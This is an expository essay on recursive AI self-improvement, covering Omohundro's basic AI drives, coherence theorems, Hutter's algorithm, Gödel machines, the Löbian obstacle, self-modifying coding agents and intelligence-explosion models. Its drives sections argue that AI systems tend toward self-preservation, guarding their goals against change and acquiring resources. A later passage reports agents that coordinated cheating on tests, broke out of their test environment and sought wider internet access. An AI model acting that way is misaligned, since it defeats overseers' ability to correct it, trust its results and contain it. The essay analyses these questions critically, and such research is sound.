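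Omohundro qualified his account in 2008, saying that a system would have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Full rationality usually requires far too much computation. An agent with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each of ten steps faces 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Real systems can therefore at best approach full rationality, and a system might sensibly leave many small faults uncorrected.

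### What the theorems prove

At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro described it as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. The original theorem, by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, says something different. It starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known odds:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
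- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

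The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. It doesn't mention exploitation or wasted resources.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that AI safety writers had cited as "coherence theorems". He found none proving that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns choices that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley thinks the 2007 paper was probably the original source of the mistake, because Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities and overlooked the Completeness and Continuity axioms.

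Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. It rules out "preferential gaps", where an agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, even though it still has to choose one. Thornley illustrated this with an agent who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but many people would still have no preference.

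Gaps in preferences can lose someone money, but the loss is avoidable. Someone who has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without a dollar, might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley showed that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent can avoid the loss and still have incomplete preferences, which no utility function represents.

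In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a reader compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because someone can dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that none of the cited theorems states the claim in dispute. The reader has a point about the title, since a theorem with doubtful assumptions is still a theorem. But anyone who applies one to future AI has to argue that future AI will satisfy its assumptions, and the Palo Alto loop only supports a ban on circular preferences.

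An agent can violate Continuity without being sure to lose anything. For example, it might pay a cent to avoid any risk of some catastrophe, even a chance of one in a trillion. That may look foolish, but the cent might have prevented the catastrophe. According to Harris's summary of his work, the philosopher Adam Bales went further. He denied that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility is enough to predict what it will do.

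Bales's last point would stand even if the theorem were exactly what Omohundro needed. A tourist who enjoys driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back spends the same money on the same route as the agent with circular preferences, but is rational because the journey is the goal. An observer who saw only the driving couldn't tell the tourist from the agent. Expected utility theory can therefore predict behaviour only if we also assume something about what an agent cares about, such as where it ends up.

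In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Rohin Shah and other critics of this line of thought by defending a pressure towards goal-directedness. This is a more modest and better claim than the theorem Omohundro announced. A system that notices it is wasting fuel by its own standards has a reason to stop, even if its preferences never become complete. How far the pressure moves it towards goal-directedness depends on how often it finds such waste and how many resources each repair takes.

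### Dividing up resources

The most exact part of Omohundro's account concerns how a self-improving system would divide its resources among its own parts. Suppose a system has to run two programs, one after the other, and each runs faster if it gets more space. With $s_1$ units the first takes $100/s_1$ seconds, and with $s_2$ units the second takes $400/s_2$ seconds. The system has 30 units in all, so it has to minimise

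$$T = \frac{100}{s_1} + \frac{400}{s_2}, \qquad s_1 + s_2 = 30.$$

An equal split gives 6.7 seconds plus 26.7 seconds, or 33.3 in total. At that split, extra space would speed up the first program at a rate of 100/15², or about 0.44 seconds per unit, and the second at 400/15², or about 1.78. The system should therefore move space to the second program, and go on doing so until the two rates are equal:

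$$\frac{100}{s_1^2} = \frac{400}{s_2^2}, \quad\text{so}\quad s_2 = 2s_1.$$

The best split is 10 and 20 units. The programs then take 10 and 20 seconds, for a total of 30 seconds. The match between seconds and units is a coincidence of these numbers. At this split, extra space would speed up both programs at the same rate, one second per unit, so moving space from either program to the other would increase the total time.

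According to Omohundro's Resource Balance Principle, when a system has divided a resource as well as possible, a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every part of the system. He applied the principle to processors, learning time, the effort of proving theorems, and bodies. If enlarging the heart would help a person more than enlarging the lungs by the same amount, the heart is too small. He also applied it to memories, reasoning that a system should keep a detailed memory of what it learned from meeting a tiger, compress less useful memories and forget those that will never help it again.

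The principle of equalizing rates of gain relies on diminishing returns, which Omohundro assumed for program size. If each extra unit of space helped more than the last, the split with equal rates of gain could be the worst one, and the system should give all the space to one program. It may also be best to give no resources to a part that contributes too little, in which case its rate of gain stays below the others'.

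Deciding how to split the space takes time too, so a system could think about its work, think about how to think about it, and so on without end. Omohundro answered that the series stops when acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking. In the example with two programs, the job takes 33.3 seconds under the equal split, so thinking about this one job can't save more than that. If every level of thinking takes at least a second, 34 levels would take more time than they could save.

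The system should usually stop much sooner. Finding the best split saves 3.3 seconds, so it is worth a second of planning. Spending another second looking for a faster planning method can't save time overall, because the planning only takes a second. Looking for a faster method makes sense when the system will use it often. If the system has a thousand similar jobs to plan, spending a second to halve the planning time would save about 500 seconds.

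In practice, a system has to estimate whether more thinking is worthwhile, and that estimate itself takes thinking. A real system therefore needs a rule for when to stop that it applies without first examining it. It can examine that rule later, but only by relying on another rule. Omohundro mentioned a theoretical program by Marcus Hutter that divides its time between running its best method and searching for proof of a better one, though he said the result was not directly practical.

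### Four drives

Omohundro derived tendencies that he called drives from the concept of a rational agent. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explained that he chose the word because the same resource-related subgoals appear in a wide variety of systems, much as drives do in people and animals. A system can act against a drive if its goal tells it to, but this usually has a downside.

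At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro named four drives. The efficiency drive leads a system to do more with the resources it has, for instance by rebalancing them. The self-preservation drive arises because a system can't achieve its goals if it stops running, as with a chess program that can't win games once it is shut off. The acquisition drive arises because more space, time, matter and usable energy make most goals easier to achieve. The creativity drive leads to new methods and subgoals, and Omohundro hoped that it might even give rise to music, love and poetry. That hope has the least support, because poetry, unlike the other three drives, does not follow from the use of resources in almost any task.

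A system also has reason to protect its goal. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, the change would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. He allowed three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself in a way that rewards changing it. Second, the function might take up so much storage that deleting an unused part makes sense. Third, in an idea Omohundro credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might gain by actually coming to value revenge and letting its opponent see this, because a threat is more likely to deter if the agent would carry it out even if doing so harmed it.

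People are an awkward case for the claim that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, since people often let their aims change and sometimes welcome it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) included "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to the theory developed by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another was moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If a very intelligent system could discover such facts, and doing so changed what it valued, it might not keep its original goal. Omohundro can reply that people don't have a single explicit utility function, but then he needs some reason to think that advanced AI will have one.

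The strength of the drives also depends on the goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Even with an ordinary goal, the price of resources can limit the drive to acquire them. In the example with two programs, the shortest possible running time with $S$ units of space is $900/S$ seconds. Suppose the system can buy more space, and the price of each unit matters to it as much as a quarter of a second of running time. It will buy space until it has 60 units, then stop because another unit would save slightly less than a quarter of a second. The drive has no such limit if the system gives up nothing to get resources, as when it can take them from others without consequence and its goal gives their losses no weight.

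Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered when an AI that wants resources would fight for them and when it would cooperate. Suppose cooperation is worth 60 to the AI, successful aggression 100 and failed aggression 0. Aggression then has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the AI's needs are easy to satisfy, cooperation might be worth 95 to it, and the threshold rises to 95%. So an AI with a strong drive to acquire resources may still be peaceful if it is weak, or if people can credibly offer it most of what it wants. By the same calculation, a very powerful AI with unlimited wants is less likely to be peaceful.

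### A direction without a speed

If Omohundro is right, successive versions of a self-improving system should waste less, have more consistent preferences and keep the same goal more reliably. One could test this by letting a system take part in its own redesign and counting the circular preferences in each version.

The argument doesn't imply any particular speed. In the example with two programs, finding the best split gives a one-time saving of 10% of the running time. After that, the system needs more space or better algorithms, and the Resource Balance Principle can't be used to predict how hard these will be to find. Omohundro suggested at Stanford that very powerful computers might arrive around 2030, but he based this on extending a chart of computing power by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, not on his own theory.

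Removing vulnerabilities also doesn't have to make a system much more intelligent. Suppose someone believes that the Earth is flat and reasons from this with perfect consistency. They will lose a bet on the Earth's shape, but nobody can offer them a set of bets that they would lose whatever its shape, so they have no vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. A chess program could likewise have perfectly consistent preferences and still be bad at chess. This kind of improvement also ends once the system has no vulnerabilities left to remove.

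The four premises are compatible with a system that doubles its abilities every week and with one that reorganizes its memory and then can't improve further. Like Good's argument, they include nothing about how fast improvements get harder, and they don't establish whether runaway self-improvement would amount to a singularity.

### Do language models have goals of this kind?

Omohundro meant his argument to cover every architecture. In 2008 he listed neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, and said all of them would face the same pressures. Some later supporters were more cautious. A note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* restricts the claim to future systems whose utility function gives value to states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learners of the time, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward, because such a system might tamper with its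 own reward signal instead of doing anything in the world. Omohundro knew of this problem. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise the number in its register of wins can simply raise the number and stop playing.

Today's language models have no explicit utility function, and companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, so it is doubtful whether they belong to the class that the cautious supporters had in mind. But an incident from 2026 suggests that even without such a function, AI agents can acquire resources in the way Omohundro described.

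During tests at OpenAI, agents were given tasks that accidentally had no legitimate solution. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated in August 2026. More than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds had broken out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, said in an interview that many of their actions were not part of any narrow plan to cheat. For example, the agents had worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Their instructions did not include such aims.

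This fits the acquisition drive well but doesn't fit a simple version of the self-preservation drive, because some agents sacrificed their own environments to pass information to others. If the agent is the whole group, giving up a few members for a common purpose is no more puzzling than a company closing a branch. This again raises the question of where the "self" ends.

The incident is weaker evidence of lasting goals. An agent can gather resources for several days because its current task calls for them, then pursue something different when the task changes. To show goal protection in Omohundro's sense, a model would have to favour the same aim across unrelated tasks and give up something to keep later training from altering that aim. To support his first premise, it would also have to choose to improve itself when its instructions gave it no reason to.

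## Programs that rewrite themselves, in theory and in experiments

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's program, which Omohundro mentioned, searches for its own replacement while it runs. Hutter proved in 2002 how fast such a program would be, and a year later Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that could also rewrite the part that does the searching. Both designs depend on mathematical proof, while the self-rewriting systems people have built since then mostly depend on tests.

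### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, started from any program that solves a well-defined problem, however slowly. His algorithm looks for a faster program while it works on the problem, and divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in order of length. It keeps any proof that some other program always gives the same answer as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
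- It spends another 10% calculating what those time limits come to for the current input.
- It spends 80% running the program that has the lowest limit so far. It does this in bursts of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, starting the program from the beginning each time, so that it can change to a better one between bursts.

Hutter's algorithm comes only "within a factor of five" of the best program mainly because of the bursts. Suppose the best program needs 1,024 steps and the algorithm has already found it. The program has to finish in fewer steps than the burst allows, so a burst of 1,024 is just too short and the answer comes in the burst of 2,048. Counting that burst in full, the bursts add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps. They get only 80% of the algorithm's time, so the whole job takes the time of 5,119 steps, about five times 1,024.

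More generally, let $p$ be any program that provably gives the right answers, and provably does so within time $t_p(x)$ on input $x$. Hutter's algorithm then needs at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$, and the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input. Nobody has to know $p$ in advance. Hutter's example was multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $2n^3$ operations by the standard method and a constant times $n^{2.81}$ by a faster one. Given only the standard method, the algorithm would take about five times as long, for large enough matrices, as running the faster method directly.

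The problem is how large "large enough" is, because the constant $c_p$ covers the search for the proof and roughly doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. A proof that an interesting program is correct would surely be longer than 500 bits, which is only about 60 characters of ordinary text, and there are already about 2<sup>501</sup> strings of that length or shorter. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks that constants beyond 2<sup>500</sup> don't even make sense within this universe. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He pointed out that the algorithm incurs $c_p$ only once if it keeps its place in the list of proofs for the next input, though this doesn't shorten the wait for the first answer. He also hoped that better theorem provers would reduce the constant.

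Hutter's algorithm replaces the program it runs but never changes how it searches, so finding a faster program doesn't make the next search any faster. It couldn't even accept a copy of itself if it found one during the search. The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that a formal proof of the algorithm's correctness would also prove that its proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

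### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's objection to designs like Hutter's was that their proof searchers are fixed, so they can never remove the enormous constants. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine with no unchangeable software. It works like this:

1. **The machine has a description of itself.** Its starting program contains axioms about its hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about its environment, and the starting program itself. This isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
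2. **It has a utility function.** Schmidhuber's usual choice was the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ is its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is an average over what might happen. Time spent on computation counts as a cost.

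3. **It searches for proofs while it works.** An ordinary problem solver deals with the environment. Alongside it, a proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, giving more time to those that it starts out rating as more probable. These programs can add only axioms and valid inferences, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
4. **It looks for one kind of theorem.** The theorem compares switching to some new code at a particular moment $t_1$ with carrying on as before:

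$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

5. **It rewrites itself only after proving such a theorem.** If there is still time before $t_1$, it hands control to the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

A Gödel machine's rewrite doesn't have to be large. Schmidhuber imagined a machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. It doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it may prove that setting off now is better than staying at home. The rewrite doesn't have to make the machine more capable either. If the environment rewards pressing one lever forever, the machine may prove that it should delete its proof searcher and just press the lever, which would end its self-improvement.

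Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching to the new code has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof is short, because the utility of not switching already includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would save an hour a day for the remaining 100 days but would delete the searcher. If the machine's axioms imply that the searcher would otherwise find, within a week, a rewrite that saves three hours a day, waiting saves 93 × 3 = 279 hours and switching saves only 100. The claim that switching has higher utility is then false, so a machine with true axioms will not prove it.

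This kind of optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the proof searcher that the designers supply. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the machine has an axiom that the shops close at 8.30 when they close at 8, it can prove that a useless trip is worthwhile. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that an agent that relies on proof has to assume how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

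The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a Gödel machine will ever rewrite itself, because the theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could prove and exploit drastic reductions in the huge constants that slow down Hutter's algorithm. But the original searcher has to find the first such reduction, and it has large constants of its own. Whether it would find one in a reasonable time depends on the length of the first useful proof, which the theorem doesn't settle.

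### Changes that a machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long to find in time. He said this should not worry anyone, because people can't do much about such improvements either. This seems wrong, because people often adopt unproved improvements, usually after trying them out. An engineer might switch to a sorting method that has been faster on a million real files, without proof that it will be faster on the next one.

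A Gödel machine can also use evidence. It can turn its observations into theorems, and its axioms can include probability theory, so it might prove that the new sorting method has a higher *expected* utility. But it still needs axioms about how past files relate to future ones, and it has to find the proof in time.

A further problem arises when the new code will itself act on proofs. It comes from Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any proof system at least as strong as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. Now suppose that an agent takes only actions that it can prove safe, and is thinking of building a successor that uses the same proof system and follows the same rule:

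1. The agent can't predict every action that the successor will take, especially if the successor is more intelligent. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.
2. For each action, this guarantee says that if the system proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this about each action could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

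So an agent whose proofs are reliable can't prove the guarantee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this "Löbian obstacle" for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An agent can prove the guarantee for a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

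*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same difficulty in a machine that rewrites its own code, since the machine can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. One remedy is to let the new program prove theorems but not act. The old program can then check each proof without having to trust the new program in general. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean leaving some parts of the code off limits.

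A Gödel machine doesn't need to rely on its successor's proofs if it switches to code that only presses a lever. But Schmidhuber suggested that it may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, and this looks harder than he thought. The extra speed helps by making later rewrites come sooner, so the machine would have to prove that those rewrites will be good. That proof can't simply use the claim that whatever the machine proves is true.

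Several writers have looked for ways around the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treated it as part of the larger problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions much more intelligent than itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credited Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can approve a successor it considers very likely to be right, without proving that the successor never makes a mistake. Armstrong didn't show when such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketched some first results for agents that maximise expected utility.

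Yampolskiy analysed a different kind of limit, which comes from computation itself and applies however a system chooses its changes. For example, any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so self-improvement can reduce its worst case by at most about 5%. A program can still improve in other ways, such as by using faster hardware or sorting fewer items.

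Löb's obstacle and the problem of unprovable improvements constrain only systems that require proof. A system that tests changes instead can adopt a good change that nobody can prove to be good, but it will also adopt some bad changes that pass its tests. Neither approach can judge every change correctly, because no general procedure can tell, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this result in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A Gödel machine rejects any change it can't prove to be an improvement, so it misses some improvements.

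### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, by a team that included the computer scientist Jeff Clune, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools for editing files. The system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent edits its own program in response to records of tasks it failed. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with lower scores are also kept, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later.

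The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Only the program around the language model changed, while the model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing from the archive stayed fixed. The benchmarks test coding, which the agent also uses to edit itself, so a better score is at least relevant to the next improvement. Scores rose less in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes to later versions, which suggests that some of the gains helped to produce further gains.

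Later systems changed other parts of this design. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be, because the agent with the best score now may not have the best descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate periods meant to keep the standard from shifting too quickly. It is the only system described here that revises its own standard of success, which makes progress harder to judge because a higher score might only mean that the standard has become easier.

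Most systems are closer to the original Darwin Gödel Machine. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 of them and reports that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as software tests or an answer key. The procedure that produces the improvements hardly ever changes, even when the rest of the system does. Gong and colleagues likewise note that many current systems carry changes forward without changing how they make them.

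*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes 13 rounds of changes to a model's "harness", meaning the instructions, tools and other software around it, while the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model stayed the same. Each round included two proposed changes, and a judge accepted 18 of the 26. The system kept at most one per round, or 10 in total. The average score on 48 development tasks rose from 15.6% to 22.5% over the first three rounds, with successive gains of 4.8, 1.7 and 0.4 points.

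The gains did not keep shrinking, since a later harness reached 30.5%. But when the experimenters doubled the amount of text the model could take in, the same harness scored 26.9%. That drop of 3.6 points is larger than the combined gains of the second and third rounds, so a change in test conditions could easily hide a round's gain or produce a false one. When the experimenters removed components one at a time, they found that only four of the ten changes were important: three changes to the tools and a file of lessons from earlier attempts.

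### Four rounds on a larger model

A-Evolve-Training (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), the system that Live Science cited, changes the model's weights as well. AI agents carried out the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, which is the training that follows its basic training. In each round, eight agents started from the same code and base model. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven tried changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then used a summary of the results to rewrite the search policy for the next round. Once people had prepared the starting code, nobody intervened until the final submission.

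The system had an internal test and also submitted models to the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. In the third round, the agents had raised the internal score a great deal, mainly by training the model on equation puzzles, its weakest area, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on the puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. The search policy for the fourth round therefore targeted changes that would help on the leaderboard, even if they lowered the internal score.

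Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. Impressively, nobody had to point out the problem. But the agent that wrote the search policy already had instructions, which it couldn't change, to treat the leaderboard as decisive and to watch the gap between the two scores. So the system revised its tactics under a standard that people had fixed. It also consulted the leaderboard after each round, so the final score partly measures how well it adapted to that particular leaderboard.

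The base model, the starting code, the evaluation method and these basic instructions all stayed fixed. Even a winning recipe never became the new starting code, and the agents that trained the models kept no memory between rounds. Shi and colleagues had first tried a design more like a human research team, in which specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, but hidden variations accumulated until the researchers could no longer tell which changes had helped. In the design that worked, very little accumulated except the search policy and a list of what the system had learned.

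The scores show little sign of recursion. With the same number of agents in each round, the leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Gains probably get harder to find near the top of a leaderboard, so the search policy may still have improved, but there is no evidence here that later gains became easier. Shi and colleagues also acknowledged that they ran the experiment only once, with one base model and one benchmark. They have since used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but without a human result for comparison, these runs show only that the process can finish at those sizes.

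### Improvement where answers can be checked

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the largest review of this research, covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It found that almost all of them describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with an automatic signal doing the scoring and people checking the results. The review ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable signals, followed by software tests and other results of running a program, then models that judge other models' work, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers.

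Chen and colleagues observed that systems had shown the strongest self-improvement where the signal was most reliable. Their best examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. It has found faster ways to run matrix multiplication, the problem in Hutter's example, and Google has used these and other results in its AI infrastructure. Systems also train on mathematical problems whose answers a proof checker can verify, so proof is useful again, though in a smaller role than Schmidhuber gave it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin would go further and require a program's changes to itself to carry proofs. A system could, for instance, prove that a change preserves some safety property and test whether the change helps.

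Chen and colleagues describe the observation about reliable signals as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One person classified the papers, and the AI companies do not publish all their most advanced work. The pattern may also partly reflect what researchers can measure. If a system became better at choosing research questions, nobody would have a quick way to show it, so the gain would be less likely to appear in a paper.

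An experiment called Mirror Loop gives somewhat better evidence, because it varied the outside signal and measured the effect. When models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside information, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Less change isn't necessarily bad, since a good answer needs fewer corrections, but a single outside check after the third revision was enough to increase the amount of change again. Chen and colleagues found that nobody had established how much outside checking a system needs to keep improving.

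Choosing what to work on is harder to check than the work itself. For example, a system with a perfect proof checker could still go on proving theorems that nobody needs. In a test that Chen and colleagues describe, twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals whose quality human reviewers had already judged, and the models were consistently too optimistic. Better ratings would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to come up with the proposals and notice when a highly rated question is no longer worth asking.

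### A proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the limits of current systems, based on the systems' access to information about themselves. They start from von Neumann's idea of a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines. For AI, they propose a threshold of "introspection", meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation and make targeted changes to it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain and use its own full description. They use this theorem to construct programs that simulate and modify themselves, and prove that these programs are equivalent, in a specified sense, to Schmidhuber's machine.

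Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can comment on its own reasoning, but there is no evidence that it has full access to its weights or can work out what changing them would do. They present the threshold as a hypothesis, and say that Kleene's theorem doesn't by itself show that current models fall below it. They also have no single scale for measuring how close a model is to the threshold.

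Their threshold concerns complete, autonomous self-improvement, and a system can make a good deal of progress without it. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores by changing the readable program around a model it could not read. Biological evolution made much more progress without simulating anything. Full access to itself doesn't guarantee that a system will improve, since a Gödel machine has such access from the start and may still never find a useful proof.

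Access may also be easier to supply than understanding. A language model can't inspect all of its own weights while it answers a question, but an AI agent working in a laboratory could open the file that contains them and run experiments on a copy. It still wouldn't understand what the numbers do.

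## When self-improvement would become explosive

A system that gets better at improving itself may still slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore saw the central question about Good's explosion as how much intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to find better algorithms or get more computing power. He called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and he started from a simpler process, the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor.

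### A chain reaction

A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky made the corresponding claim about intelligence, that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement "of similar magnitude".

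If each improvement triggers 0.9 further ones on average, the first leads to 0.9, those lead to 0.81, and so on, and the total never exceeds 10. At 0.99 the limit is 100, and at 1 or more there is no limit. The condition about magnitude is needed because in the series of 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, every improvement triggers exactly one other, but the total never exceeds 20. Each improvement is half the size of the one before, so *k* measured by size is only 0.5.

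Above the threshold, the speed of growth also depends on the delay between one generation and the next. In Enrico Fermi's reactor of 1942, *k*, the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the last, was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave Fermi plenty of time to shut the reactor down. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before it could use its latest idea would improve more slowly than one that could rewrite its software at once.

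Yudkowsky described the case for several values of *k*. One argument for an "intelligence fizzle", with *k* below 1, is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each further step. If the gain from work is its logarithm (to base 10), 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the gain only to 3.001. The world economy suggests a *k* just above 1, since billions of intelligent people have been reinvesting their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential.

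Yudkowsky appealed to evolution to argue for a *k* well above 1. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster. He admitted that the comparison was "incredibly oversimplified". It is at best evidence about how quickly better brains get harder to find, because evolution wasn't using the brains to design the next ones.

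### One equation, three outcomes

Most later models replace separate improvements with a quantity that grows smoothly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses the usual equation, which in slightly different letters is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^p.$$

Here $A$ is some measure of the AI's ability, $c$ sets the initial pace, and $p$ is how strongly present ability affects the speed of further progress. With $p = 1$, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and $c$ is 0.1 a year, so that growth starts at 10% a year whatever $p$ is. The solutions for three values of $p$ are

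$$A = (1 + 0.05t)^2, \qquad A = e^{0.1t}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{(1 - 0.05t)^2}.$$

| | After 10 years | 15 years | 19 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| $p = 1$ | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| $p = 1.5$ | 4 | 16 | 400 | no finite value |

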